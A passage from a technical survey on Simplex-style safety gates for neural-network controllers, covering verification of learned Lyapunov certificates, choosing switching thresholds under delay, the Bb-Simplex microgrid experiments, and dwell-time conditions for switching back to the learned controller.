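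V is only a candidate until it is checked, because a good fit to the samples does not guarantee anything about the states between them. Liu tested a candidate for a plant with ten state variables on 2²⁰ (about a million) random points, and every point inside the proposed region passed. Liu calls this numerical evidence rather than a certificate. In ten dimensions, a box a quarter as wide as the domain in every direction has about a millionth of the domain's volume, so 2²⁰ uniformly random points would miss it entirely about 37% of the time.

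*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that shows how misleading simulations can be. Controllers for a cart that balances a pole were trained without the second training stage, which removes counterexamples. In every training run, all the sampled trajectories returned to the target, but an automated search found states where V failed to decrease, and formal verification never succeeded. The controllers may have been good, but V was not a valid certificate. A gate that relied on V's sublevel sets could have let the plant leave them.

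A verifier examines whole boxes of states instead of individual points. For each box, it calculates an upper bound on V' that holds throughout the box. If the bound is negative, the box passes; otherwise, the verifier splits it and tries again. The process ends with a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. The verifier must also check that V is positive away from the target and that the plant can't leave through the edge of the region the verifier examined. If the controller acts at discrete instants, V must instead be lower at the next instant. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that this condition also keeps the next state inside the sublevel set.

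dReal, the older solver, runs on ordinary processors. Most recent work uses α,β-CROWN, which runs on graphics processors and passes bounds through the layers of the network. Lujie Yang, Hongkai Dai and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere introduced it to this field in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024), which also covers controllers that receive only sensor readings instead of the full state. Their tests were simulations, including one of a drone with lidar. According to Mobility Engineering Tech's *Creating and Verifying Stable AI-Controlled Systems in a Rigorous, Flexible Way*, they left disturbances to future work.

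All verifiers have trouble close to the target, because V' approaches zero there and even a tiny error in the bound prevents a proof. Li and colleagues leave out a small sublevel set around the target, so they prove that the plant reaches this set but not that it converges. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) avoids this gap for a magnetically levitated iron ball by using the eigenvalues of the linearised loop near the target and dReal elsewhere. Liu multiplies a known local Lyapunov function by a positive network term, so the conditions hold near the target whatever the network's weights are. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a related design that combines a quadratic term with a network.

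### What verifiers have certified so far

The largest plant in these results with a verified decrease of V is a simulated robot arm with eight state variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) verifies the decrease and includes disturbances in its proofs. The table lists its results with those of Li and colleagues and of Liu. Areas and volumes are in the units of each plant's state variables, and percentages are shares of the box of states that each team examined.

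| Plant | States | Certified region | Verification time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-machine power system | 2 | Size not reported | 20 s | Liu |
| Pendulum | 2 | Area of about 2,950 | 4 s | Li and colleagues |
| Pendulum, disturbed | 2 | 72–75% | About 1 s | Wei and colleagues |
| Third-order system, disturbed | 3 | 40–42% | About 2 s | Wei and colleagues |
| Cart with pole | 4 | Volume of about 306 | 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
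| Cart with pole, disturbed | 4 | 5.4% | 14–79 s | Wei and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | One invariant set, no proof of convergence | 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Planar quadrotor, disturbed | 6 | Size not reported | 8.5 minutes | Wei and colleagues |
| Robot arm, disturbed | 8 | Size not reported | 9.5 hours | Wei and colleagues |

The times depend on the size of the region as well as the quality of the verifier. For the cart-pole, Wei and colleagues certified a region with a volume of about 0.5 in under two minutes, whereas Li and colleagues needed 21 hours to certify one with a volume of 306. The comparison is rough because the two carts have different parameters, but a fast proof of a small region may be of little use to a gate.

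The proofs for the larger plants also cover only small disturbances. For the robot arm, the limit is a vertical force of 0.025 newtons at the tip, roughly the weight of a 2.5-gram object, so an arm that has to lift anything heavier would need a new proof.

The gains over older methods are considerable, however. On the pendulum, Wei and colleagues measured a certified region of 23% of the box for a standard linear controller with a quadratic V, 29% for Chang and colleagues' 2019 method and at least 72% for their own. On the third-order system, the figures were 0.1%, 2.6% and at least 40%. Part of the improvement comes from the controller, which Wei and colleagues trained together with V. Li and colleagues also report that Chang's method does not make the controller send the correct resting command at the target, so the target is not an equilibrium and the claim of convergence is unsound.

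Some of the larger regions reported in this literature have not been proven. Li and colleagues report a region for the planar quadrotor more than 150,000 times larger than the previous best, but they checked it only by searching for counterexamples. For a quadrotor with twelve states, they simulated over a million trajectories and all converged, but longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov conditions.

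Progress slows down because of the number of boxes the verifier needs. Wei and colleagues show that if a verifier uses only information about how steep the function is, the worst-case number of boxes grows as (1/δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of states and δ is the required precision. If it also uses information about how sharply the function curves, the exponent falls to n/2, though growth is still exponential in n. For eight states and δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, this reduces the number of boxes from 10¹⁶ to 10⁸.

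Network size also affects how long verification takes. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a verifier that divides the state space into regions where the network is linear. The verifier took 25 minutes on a network with only 80 neurons, for which α,β-CROWN had reached no result after two hours.

Accepting a weaker guarantee can make it possible to certify systems with more states. *SCORE* (2026) gave each method ten minutes and found that neural candidates with a solver reached at most ten states, while its own statistical method reached 500. But a statistical certificate leaves some probability that the region contains bad states, and an unrestricted learned controller could steer the system into them. The test plant was also linear, and for a linear plant with 500 states, solving the Lyapunov equation gives a proof within seconds. Engineers with a large plant may therefore do better to choose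 a fallback controller that makes the closed loop nearly linear and accept a smaller region.

A candidate certificate can come from any source if the check is sound. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose the certificates, and a solver or the proof assistant Lean checks them.

It matters which plant the verifier checks. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) involves proving stability for a planar quadrotor whose equations of motion are replaced by a small network trained to approximate them. The network contains no trigonometric functions, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. A proof for the network extends to the quadrotor's own equations only if someone also bounds the approximation error and shows that V still decreases when that error acts as a disturbance.

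## Deciding when to take control away from the learned controller

Once engineers have certified a recoverable region R, they must decide how early the gate should switch to the fallback controller. The gate must switch before the state reaches the edge of R, because it measures the plant only at intervals, its software takes time to compute, and the actuators take time to respond. During this delay, the learned controller may still be pushing the state outwards.

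### The recoverability condition

Each time the gate leaves the learned controller in charge, it commits the plant until the fallback controller can next act. Let T be the longest time this can take, counted from the measurement behind the gate's decision. The decision is sound if

for every sequence of commands in U and every permitted disturbance during the next T seconds, the state stays in R.

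If the gate cannot confirm this, it must switch immediately.

T includes a full sampling period because the plant may cross the threshold just after a measurement. If the gate measures every 20 milliseconds, it can miss the crossing for almost that long. If it then takes 5 milliseconds to process the sensor signal and 5 to compute a decision, and the actuator takes 20 to carry out the new command, T is 50 milliseconds. Each figure must be a worst case, because a single late response can let the plant become unstable even if the gate is fast enough on average.

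### From a growth bound to a trip level

If R contains every state with V < c, the gate can enforce the condition with one comparison. It switches when V reaches a trip level v, chosen low enough that V cannot grow from v to c within T seconds.

The simplest way to find v is to compute M, the largest value of V' over all states in this set, all permitted commands and all permitted disturbances. V can gain at most MT, so any v below c − MT is safe. But this treats V as if it always grew at its fastest rate, which wastes part of the region. A bound that depends on V is usually better. If V' ≤ aV + b for some positive a and b, then

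V(T) + b/a ≤ (V(0) + b/a)·e^(aT),

and V stays below c if

v < (c + b/a)·e^(−aT) − b/a.

In the running example, x' = x + u + d, we can use |x| in place of V = x²/2 because both have the same sublevel sets. The worst case at a positive x is a command of +1 together with a disturbance of +0.1, so |x| grows at a rate of at most |x| + 1.1. The recoverable region is |x| < 0.9. With a = 1, b = 1.1 and c = 0.9, the trip level must satisfy

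trip level < 2e^(−T) − 1.1.

The table compares this limit with the one from the constant bound, for which V' ≤ 0.9 × (0.9 + 1.1) = 1.8 and V must start below 0.405 − 1.8T. Both columns give limits on |x|.

| T in seconds | Limit from 2e^(−T) − 1.1 | Limit from the constant bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| 0.05 | 0.802 | 0.794 |
| 0.1 | 0.710 | 0.671 |
| 0.2 | 0.537 | 0.300 |
| 0.4 | 0.241 | None |
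| 0.6 | None | None |

For a fast gate, the crude bound is nearly as good as the sharp one. At T = 0.2 seconds, it misses almost half of the usable range, and beyond 0.225 seconds it yields no trip level, although one exists until T reaches ln(2/1.1) = 0.598 seconds.

The trip level of 0.8 used earlier for the endless cycle is admissible only if T is below about 0.051 seconds. With T = 0.2, a state just under 0.8 could reach 1.22 before the fallback controller acts, and no controller with the same actuator could bring it back from there.

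### Slow gates on fast plants

The limit of 0.598 seconds depends on how unstable the plant is. For x' = λx + u + d, with commands up to U and disturbances up to D in size, the same calculation gives a positive trip level only if

T < (1/λ)·ln(2U/(U + D)).

A plant with λ = 10 therefore needs a gate that acts within 60 milliseconds if D/U is the same as in the running example. Without a disturbance, the limit is ln 2/λ, the time the uncontrolled plant takes to double its distance from the target.

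A stronger actuator does not raise that limit, because it enlarges the recoverable region but also lets the learned controller push harder by the same factor. It helps only by making the disturbance smaller relative to the actuator's strength.

The same rule applies to a pole balanced on a cart-like base. If the pole is a weight on a light rod of length ℓ, small leans grow at the rate λ = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Without disturbances, the gate has at most 0.22 seconds to switch to the fallback controller for a 1-metre rod, and 0.07 seconds for a 10-centimetre rod. If the gate takes longer, the worst command could drive a pole that starts upright and at rest into a state from which no controller with the same actuator could recover it.

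A gate can stop being useful while it is still safe. In the running example, the fallback controller is guaranteed only to bring the state within about 0.1 of the target. Once T exceeds 0.511 seconds, the trip level is below 0.1, so a steady disturbance can keep the state above the trip level, and the learned controller may never regain control.

If engineers cannot make the gate faster, they can limit the learned controller's authority. If the gate clips the learned controller's commands to between −0.5 and 0.5 but lets the fallback controller use the full range, the worst growth rate falls to |x| + 0.6, and the trip level must be below 1.5e^(−T) − 0.6. At T = 0.2 seconds, this raises the limit on the trip level from 0.537 to 0.628, and a workable trip level now exists for any T below 0.916 seconds. However, the network can never use more than half of the actuator's strength, even when it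 should.

### Checking the proposed command as well as the state

A threshold on the state has to allow for the worst possible command, even when the network's actual command is good. In the running example with T = 0.2, the gate takes over at x = 0.6 even if the learned controller commands −1, which is exactly what the fallback controller would send.

*A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, describes a gate that avoids this by checking the state and the proposed command together. In every decision period, the gate computes all states that the plant could reach under that command. It then tests whether the plant is sure to avoid forbidden states throughout the period and end it in R, a test that Damare and colleagues later adopted. The plant may leave R during the period, since the fallback controller can take over only at the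 end.

In the running example, suppose that the gate holds the proposed command u constant for T seconds. The state then finishes below 0.9 under the worst disturbance if

x < (1 + u)·e^(−T) − u − 0.1,

with a mirror-image condition for negative x. With T = 0.2, the limit is 0.537 for u = 1, 0.719 for u = 0 and 0.9 for u = −1. The network loses control only when its own command is dangerous. The check can also work when the gate is too slow for any threshold on the state. With T = 0.6, a command of zero is still acceptable for |x| < 0.449.

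These gains depend on the plant receiving the command that the gate checked. If the learned controller updates faster than the gate and can change its command between checks, the prediction guarantees nothing, whereas a threshold that allows for every command remains valid. If there is a delay between the measurement and the actuator's response, the gate must use the commands already sent to predict where the plant will be when the new command takes effect.

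Yang and colleagues require the prediction to finish within one decision period and cite an existing online algorithm that was tested on systems with up to 30 dimensions. Alternatively, they suggest dividing the states and commands into cells and storing each cell's reachable set in a table. The gate then only looks up a result, but it intervenes earlier because each entry must cover the worst case in its cell.

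The prediction covers only one period, so the wrapping effect has little time to build up. Yang and colleagues obtain R itself from a barrier certificate rather than from reachability analysis. A barrier certificate is a Lyapunov-like function that separates safe trajectories from forbidden states.

### How Bb-Simplex derives its switching condition

Damare and colleagues replace even this short reachability calculation with a polynomial. Their method, barrier-based Simplex or Bb-Simplex, starts with a barrier certificate h for the fallback controller. The function h is negative at every forbidden state, and under the fallback controller it satisfies

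h' ≥ −σ(h),

where σ is an increasing function with σ(0) = 0. The closer h is to zero, the more slowly it may fall, so a plant that starts with h > 0 never reaches a forbidden state. All states with h > 0 are therefore recoverable. For their power-grid application, Damare and colleagues started with the largest suitable sublevel set of a Lyapunov function and used sum-of-squares programming to expand it into other shapes.

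The gate then predicts h at the end of the next control period, η seconds ahead, on the assumption that the plant receives the proposed command u throughout. It uses a Taylor expansion of degree n:

ĥ = h + h'·η + h''·η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾·ηⁿ/n!

The derivatives follow from the equations of motion by the chain rule, so the designer can derive them as formulas in x and u before the plant runs. The true value can differ from ĥ by at most

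λ(u) = max |h⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾|·ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)!,

where the maximum is over a box of admissible states and λ now stands for the error bound, not a growth rate. This bound is valid only if the plant stays in the box for the whole period. The designer therefore computes how far each state variable could move in one period and shrinks the box by that amount. The gate switches to the fallback controller if ĥ − λ(u) ≤ 0 or if the state is outside the shrunken box.

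Take the running example without a disturbance, and let the states with |x| > 0.9 be forbidden. The function h = 0.81 − x² serves as the certificate, the admissible box is |x| ≤ 0.9, and the control period is 0.05 seconds. At x = 0.8 the network proposes +1. Then h = 0.17, h' = −2.88 and h'' = −9.36, and an expansion of degree 2 gives

ĥ = 0.17 − 0.144 − 0.0117 = 0.0143.

The third derivative is at most 25.08 in size, so the error is at most 0.0005 and h will be at least 0.0138 at the end of the period. The state can rise by at most 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095, so a state below 0.805 will stay in the box. The state passes both tests, so the gate accepts the command. An exact calculation gives h = 0.01382, compared with a guaranteed minimum of 0.01378.

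However, the published proof has a gap because it treats ĥ − λ(u) as a lower bound on h throughout the period, although ĥ predicts h only at the end. For example, suppose a plant moves in a plane according to x' = u₁ and y' = u₂, with forbidden states y < −x² and h = y + x². A fallback controller that always moves straight up keeps every permitted state safe. But a command that carries the plant from (−1, −0.5) to (1, −0.5) in one period passes the test, because h is 0.5 at both ends and the degree-2 Taylor expansion is exact. Halfway across, h is −0.5 and the plant is in a forbidden state. The gate can close the gap by checking the minimum of the Taylor polynomial over the whole period instead of its value at the end.

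Damare and colleagues computed λ(u) with MATLAB's fmincon, which searches for a local optimum. If it misses the highest peak of the derivative, λ(u) is too small and the switching condition does not prove stability. Interval arithmetic, which computes a guaranteed range for a formula over a whole box, would give a reliable bound.

### The microgrid experiments

Damare and colleagues tested the method on a simulated microgrid, a small power network with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. The task was to keep the output voltage of the solar inverter within 3% of 0.48 kilovolts. The fallback controller was a droop controller, a standard design that adjusts the voltage in proportion to the power drawn. The learned controller was a neural network with four hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning on a million simulated steps. The microgrid ran in RTDS, a real-time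 simulator that the power industry uses, with a control period of 3.2 milliseconds.

To test whether the gate intervened too early, the team replaced the network with a controller that kept driving the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the gate switched after 127.4 control periods on average. Without it, the voltage would have crossed the limit after 130.2 periods. The gate therefore acted about 9 milliseconds before a violation, when the voltage was on average 0.46% below the limit. Switching this early restricts the controller only slightly, but the team tested only one kind of bad command and one of the three grid configurations.

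The experiments also show that the network was faster than the droop controller, which is why an operator might want it. The network brought the voltage close to its target in 67.5 to 81.1 milliseconds on average, depending on the configuration, whereas the droop controller took 102.3 to 115.7 milliseconds. The gate never intervened in these runs.

The team then searched 100,000 starting states per configuration for small changes to the network's input that would cause a dangerous command. They found 8, 6 and 5 in the three configurations. All 19 caused a violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the gate. These attacks are a useful test of the software, but they can't show that the gate stops every attack.

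The network ran on a computer off campus, and a round trip took 4.34 milliseconds, longer than a control period, so every command arrived one period late. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the gate checks the late command against the current state. Only delays between the gate's measurement and the actuator's response count towards T, and the published switching condition has no term for those delays.

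The condition also assumes exact equations of motion. Damare and colleagues derived it from a simplified model whose voltage differed from the detailed simulator's by up to 0.21% over 100 trajectories per configuration. That difference is not negligible compared with a safety margin of 0.46%.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics*, added error bounds for such cases in a later revision. According to Stony Brook University (2023), where the team works, this required changes to the certificate's definition, the switching condition and the method for deriving it. The idea behind the new switching condition is to subtract a margin for the model's error. If the model's prediction is within ε of the real state after one period, and h changes by at most G per unit of distance, the gate must subtract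 a further Gε from ĥ − λ(u). The certificate needs its own margin because the fallback controller also acts on the real plant rather than on the model.

The revision also covers plants that are themselves hybrid. A battery, for example, follows different equations when it charges and when it discharges. The earlier experiments left out any run in which the battery changed mode. A hybrid plant needs a certificate for each mode and a proof that changing mode never takes it from a certified state to an uncertified one. The gate repeats the Taylor check for every mode the plant could enter within the period. The team proved the hybrid version correct and tested the extensions on a model of a real microgrid. The 2025 journal version reports that the gate still switched only a few control periods before a violation would have occurred.

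Wintz and Sanfelice, in *Forward Invariance-Based Hybrid Control Using Uncertified Controllers*, object that Bb-Simplex is too cautious because it allows only box-shaped limits and uses the fastest motion anywhere in the box. This matters more the farther the plant can move in one control period. In the microgrid, the extra caution amounted to about three periods. With a faster plant or a slower gate, the shrunken box could be much smaller than R.

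Their own gate uses the rate of change instead. It switches to the fallback controller only if the state is near the boundary and the learned controller is not moving it away fast enough. They prove that the plant stays in the permitted set. The proof assumes that the gate monitors the plant continuously, that the learned controller is a fixed function of the state, and that the closed-loop equations are continuous. In one simulation, an optimising controller with random computation delays steered the plant into an obstacle, and the gate prevented the collision. This result is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it because that controller is not a fixed function of the state. To cover an arbitrary network and a gate with delays, the designer would have to add a margin based on T.

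### Why the plant stays recoverable

We argued earlier, by induction, that the plant is in R at the start of every control period, and Yang and colleagues proved this for their gate. The same argument covers a threshold on the state and a gate with delays, if each period runs from one moment when the gate's decision takes effect at the actuators to the next. We call these moments s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on.

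The plant is in R at s_0 by assumption. If it is in R at s_k, it avoids every forbidden state until s_(k+1) and is in R at s_(k+1). The gate's test has established this if the learned controller is used, and otherwise the fallback controller keeps the plant in R. Because the decisions are a fixed time apart, the guarantee holds for all future time.

Since the proof uses no property of the network, Damare and colleagues could retrain theirs while the fallback controller was running the microgrid. The proof does, however, rely on these assumptions:

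- The plant is in R when the first decision takes effect. If engineers switch the gate on while the plant is already outside R, the guarantee never begins.
- R is correct for the fallback controller as it runs on the machine, including its sampling and delays. A certificate for a controller that responds instantly does not automatically cover one that updates every 50 milliseconds.
- The equations of motion and the limits on the disturbance hold for the real plant, or the gate's margin covers the difference.
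- The gate knows the state, or its margin allows for the sensor error.
- T is a true upper bound. A single computation that overruns can invalidate the step from s_k to s_(k+1), unless the gate has a stored backup command that it has already checked.
- The plant receives the command that the gate checked, held for the whole period. A threshold on the state needs less, because the command may vary as long as it stays within the limits used to calculate the threshold.
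- The gate, the fallback controller and the actuators keep working. Even a partly weakened actuator can make R smaller than the certified set.
- The gate tests every command from the learned controller, including the first one after it returns control. The decision rule that Damare and colleagues print does not test that first command, so a separate rule for returning control has to guarantee that it is safe.

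## Deciding when to give control back

Once the fallback controller has brought the plant well inside the recoverable region, the gate can return control to the learned controller. According to *Neural Simplex Architecture*, the original Simplex design disabled a controller after one unrecoverable command and kept it off until someone re-enabled it by hand. This is safe, but after a single bad command the operator loses the learned controller's better performance for the rest of the run.

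Returning control to the learned controller automatically keeps the plant recoverable as long as the gate also tests the first command after the return. This doesn't guarantee stability, because switching between the controllers can drive the plant away from its target even if both work well on their own.

### Two stable modes that diverge together

Suppose a plant with two state variables, p and q, follows x' = A₁x under the fallback controller and x' = A₂x under the learned controller. A₁ has rows (−0.1, 1) and (−4, −0.1), and A₂ has rows (−0.1, 4) and (−1, −0.1). Both matrices have eigenvalues −0.1 ± 2i, so the plant is stable under either controller alone. In both cases, the state spirals slowly in towards the target, circling it every 3.14 seconds. The fallback spiral is twice as wide along the q axis as along the p axis, and the learned spiral is twice as wide along p as along q.

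The state starts at p = 1, q = 0 with the fallback controller active. A quarter turn takes 0.785 seconds and carries the state to the q axis, at a distance of 2e^(−0.0785) = 1.85 from the target. If the gate then switches to the learned controller, the next quarter turn carries the state back to the p axis and multiplies the distance by 1.85 again. After a full turn with four switches, the state is 11.7 times as far from the target as at the start.

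If the gate follows this schedule by time alone, the state diverges from every starting point with p ≠ 0. If it uses the two modes in the opposite order, starting from p = 1, q = 0, each quarter turn shrinks the distance to 46% of its previous value. The same two controllers can therefore destabilize the loop or improve it, depending only on when the gate switches.

The running example cannot show this effect because it has only one state variable. Any controller that moves x towards zero reduces |x|, so two such controllers cannot undo each other's progress.

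### One Lyapunov function or several

If a single function V decreases in both modes, it is a common Lyapunov function, and the state converges under every switching pattern. The gate then needs no rule about when to switch. The two modes above have no common Lyapunov function, because V would have to decrease along a trajectory that diverges.

The alternative is to use multiple Lyapunov functions, one for each mode. For the example we can take

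V₁ = 4p² + q² and V₂ = p² + 4q².

Substituting the equations of motion gives V₁' = −0.2V₁ in the fallback mode and V₂' = −0.2V₂ in the learned mode. The proof uses the active mode's function, whose value falls between switches but can jump up at a switch, where the function changes. Neither function is ever more than four times the other. V₁ equals 4V₂ on the p axis, and V₂ equals 4V₁ on the q axis. Let μ be this largest ratio and λ the decay rate, so here μ = 4 and λ = 0.2.

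### How long a mode must stay active

Suppose that every mode stays active for at least τ seconds. From just after one switch to just after the next, the active function changes by a factor of at most

μ·e^(−λτ).

If this is less than 1, the function shrinks with every switch and the state converges exponentially. The dwell time τ must therefore satisfy

τ > ln μ/λ = ln 4/0.2 = 6.93 seconds.

This bound is sufficient but not necessary, though in the example it is close to the actual limit. The distance still grows by 15% per interval if the gate switches every 5.50 seconds (one and three-quarter turns), but it shrinks if the gate switches every 7.07 seconds (two and a quarter turns).

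*Analysis of Time-Controlled Switched Systems by Stability Preserving Mappings* (Zhai, Hu and colleagues, 2002) proves a version for linear modes without Lyapunov functions. If each mode keeps the state within K·e^(−ηt) times its starting distance from equilibrium, a dwell time above ln K/η is enough for stability. Here K = 2 and η = 0.1, which again gives 6.93 seconds. The theorem also allows the state to jump by a factor of up to β at a switch, in which case the bound becomes ln(βK)/η.

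A fixed minimum is stricter than necessary, because a long calm period can make up for a few quick switches. Hespanha and Morse showed in 1999 that it is enough to limit the average. The switching has an average dwell time of τₐ if the number of switches in every interval of length T is at most

N₀ + T/τₐ.

N₀ is the allowance for bursts. Each switch multiplies the active function by at most μ, and the function decays at rate λ in between, so

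V(t + T) ≤ μ^(N₀)·e^(−(λ − ln μ/τₐ)T)·V(t).

The exponent is negative if τₐ > ln μ/λ, the same threshold as before. But a burst can first multiply V by μ^(N₀), which is a factor of 64 when μ = 4 and N₀ = 3. For an unstable plant with limited actuators, the state has to stay inside the recoverable region throughout the burst, so the proof covers only starting states in a small part of that region.

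### A prediction and its test

*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) applies average dwell time to an AI agent that chooses among several controllers while the plant is running. The agent may also retune the controllers, and reasoning or calling other software delays its response. In the paper's theorem, retuning and delay both reduce λ, so an agent that adapts quickly or responds late has to switch less often.

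They simulated a plant with two state variables and two stable modes. With μ = 2.2 and λ = 0.609, the formula gives a threshold of 1.30 seconds without delay or retuning. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, their delay term would raise it to 2.20 seconds. In the simulations without delay, the loop became unstable at a dwell time of about 1.2 seconds according to the text, but about 1.35 seconds according to the figure caption.

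The difference matters because, under the theorem, a loop can be stable below the threshold but cannot be unstable above it. A boundary at 1.2 seconds is consistent with the theorem, but one at 1.35 seconds would mean that at least one of the constants is wrong. Eslami and Yu estimated the constants from the eigenvalues of the two modes rather than deriving them from specific Lyapunov functions. The equation they print for the simulation also contains a delayed term, which at zero delay adds to both matrices. The slower mode then decays at a rate of 0.10 instead of 0.61, and with the same μ the threshold would be 7.7 seconds. If the simulation followed that equation, the close match with 1.30 seconds is a coincidence. This does not affect the theorem, but an engineer needs proven constants to use it.

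The theorem also requires every controller that the agent can choose to be stabilising. An unrestricted network does not meet this condition.

### A learned mode that is unstable

Zhai and colleagues summarise earlier work showing that a loop with some unstable modes is still exponentially stable if the average dwell time is long enough and the unstable modes are active for a small enough share of the time. The same calculation as before gives the limit on that share.

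Let V decay at rate λ = 0.2 under the fallback controller and grow at a rate of at most g = 0.5 under the learned controller. If the learned controller is active for a share α of the time, V changes between switches at an average rate of at most

gα − λ(1 − α).

The designer wants this to be −0.1 or lower, so that enough decay is left to absorb the jumps at the switches. Solving for α gives

α ≤ (λ − 0.1)/(λ + g) = 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.

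Because of the jumps, the average dwell time must then exceed (ln 4)/0.1 ≈ 13.9 seconds. At that limit, a cycle of two phases lasts 27.7 seconds on average, and the network controls the system for at most 4 of those seconds.

The designer can avoid the dwell-time condition by using the fallback controller's V for both modes. Then μ = 1, so V doesn't jump at switches, and the system is stable if the learned controller's share of the time stays below λ/(λ + g) = 2/7. However, g may be larger when one function has to describe both modes.

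A gate has to enforce the share over short periods as well as in the long run. *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) proves asymptotic stability from long-run properties of the switching, such as its frequency and each mode's share of the time, without limiting the number of switches in every interval. That suits a switching schedule the designer controls. But if a gate enforced only a long-run share of one seventh, then after an hour under the fallback controller the network could run for ten minutes without a break, during which V could grow by a factor of e³⁰⁰. The network's time in any one stretch must be short enough to keep the plant in the recoverable region.

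The larger problem is the growth bound, V' ≤ gV. It forces V' to be zero at the target, so the network would have to send exactly the command that holds the plant there. In the running example with V = x²/2, a constant command of +1 gives

V'/V = 2 + 2/x.

The ratio rises from 6 at x = 0.5 to 42 at x = 0.05 and 402 at x = 0.005, so no finite g works. The weaker bound V' ≤ aV + b, which we used for the trip level, holds for every network but leads only to practical stability.

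The gate can enforce a growth bound by clipping the network's command to a magnitude of at most k|x|. V then grows at a rate of at most 2(1 + k). With k = 2, the network's command can be as large as the fallback controller's for |x| ≤ 0.5, where V decays at a rate of 2 under the fallback. The growth rate is then at most 6, and the network may control the system for less than a quarter of the time.

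### Waiting is safe in only one direction

Dwell-time theorems treat all modes alike, but a gate must treat the learned controller and the fallback differently. In the running example with d = 0, suppose the gate returns control at x = 0.2 and must then keep the learned controller active for at least one second. A constant input of +1 moves the state to 1.2e − 1 = 2.26 in that time, far beyond 1, the limit past which the fallback controller cannot recover the plant. Even a minimum of 0.52 seconds would be too long.

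A minimum time in the learned mode delays the switch to the fallback controller, so it counts towards the delay T in the recoverability condition. Waiting in the fallback mode is always safe, because the fallback controller can keep the plant in the recoverable region for any length of time. The timer should therefore delay only the return of control to the learned controller.

A timer that applies only in the fallback mode still guarantees a minimum average dwell time. The modes alternate, so each wait of w seconds in the fallback mode accounts for two switches, and any interval of length T contains at most 2 + 2T/w switches. The average dwell time is thus at least w/2. For the two spirals, a wait of more than 13.9 seconds in the fallback mode is enough for stability, even if the gate may take control away from the learned controller at any moment.

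### Chattering, hysteresis and timers

Suppose a gate has a single threshold at x = 0.8 and the network always sends +1. The network pushes the state up to the threshold, the fallback controller pushes it back, the gate immediately returns control to the network, and the cycle repeats. This rapid switching, called chattering, wears out actuators and can excite vibrations that the model leaves out.

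In a model with an instantaneous gate, chattering can become Zeno behaviour, meaning infinitely many switches in a finite time. The solution may then not exist beyond the time at which the switches accumulate, so a claim about "all t ≥ 0" does not cover what happens later. A stability proof for a switched loop has to rule out Zeno behaviour.

The usual remedy is hysteresis, in which the gate takes control at one threshold and returns it at another, such as 0.8 and 0.2 in the running example. The plant takes time to move between the two. With disturbances of up to 0.1, the learned phase lasts at least ln(1.9/1.3) = 0.38 seconds and the fallback phase at least 2 ln 2 = 1.39 seconds. Eslami and Yu prove that, in general, the time between switches is at least the width of the gap between the thresholds divided by the highest speed at which the plant can cross it. In the running example, this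 bound is 0.6/1.9 = 0.32 seconds, which is slightly looser but can be computed without solving the equations of motion.

The only way to widen the gap between the thresholds is to lower the return threshold, because the outer threshold is already as far out as the recoverability condition allows. But if the return threshold is below 0.1, a steady disturbance could prevent the network from ever regaining control.

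A gap that narrows from place to place may not be enough. The barrier-function gate of Wintz and Sanfelice returns control if the plant is far enough from the boundary or if the network would move it away from the boundary fast enough. They prove that every bounded trajectory has some minimum time between switches. However, this minimum can differ from one trajectory to the next, and it may be shorter than one clock cycle of the gate's processor. They also construct a trajectory that runs off to infinity while the gap between the thresholds shrinks towards zero, so the switching becomes arbitrarily fast. To guarantee a minimum time of τ everywhere, they require the distance between the two switching regions to be at least

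τ·s·e^(Lτ),

where s is the plant's speed at the moment of the switch and L limits how much its velocity can change per unit of distance. The condition has to hold for the dynamics under both controllers.

The other remedy is a timer. *Practical Stabilization of Switched Affine Systems under Dwell Time* (Cinto, Vallarella and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches for plants whose modes have the form x' = Aᵢx + bᵢ. Because of the constant term bᵢ, the target need not be a resting point of any mode. The running example with a constant command of +1 has such a mode. If no mode rests at the target, only arbitrarily fast switching can hold the plant there. With a dwell time, the best possible result is practical stability, meaning that the plant ends up in a region around the target that shrinks as the dwell time gets shorter.

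One of the designs by Cinto and colleagues forbids switching inside a small sublevel set of V, and the other forbids it until a timer has run out. If the loop starts before the timer has expired, the plant must stay in its initial mode, however bad that mode is, and may temporarily leave the region in which it is supposed to stay. Cinto and colleagues point out that this overshoot really happens and does not come from a loose proof. It disappears if the timer counts as expired at the start, so a gate should also start with its timer counted as expired.

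After that first interval, their design avoids overshoot by always switching to the mode in which V falls fastest. V is then falling at the switch, and a short enough dwell time ends before it can rise again. This works because the modes are known. An arbitrary network can output a good command at the switch and a bad one immediately afterwards, so V can rise during a forced wait in the learned mode.

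The choice of V also affects how often the gate must switch. In simulations from 500 starting states, Cinto and colleagues replaced a quadratic V with a sum of fourth powers. The shortest time between switches became 4.67 times as long outside the target region and 1.55 times as long inside it, although the new region was smaller. When the modes are known, dwell-time methods can also work with incomplete measurements. *Observer-Based Sampled-Data Stabilisation of Switched Systems with Lipschitz Nonlinearities and Dwell-Time* (2025) gives stability conditions for a controller that estimates the state from periodic sensor readings, and its examples include unstable modes.

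### The return rules of the Neural Simplex Architecture

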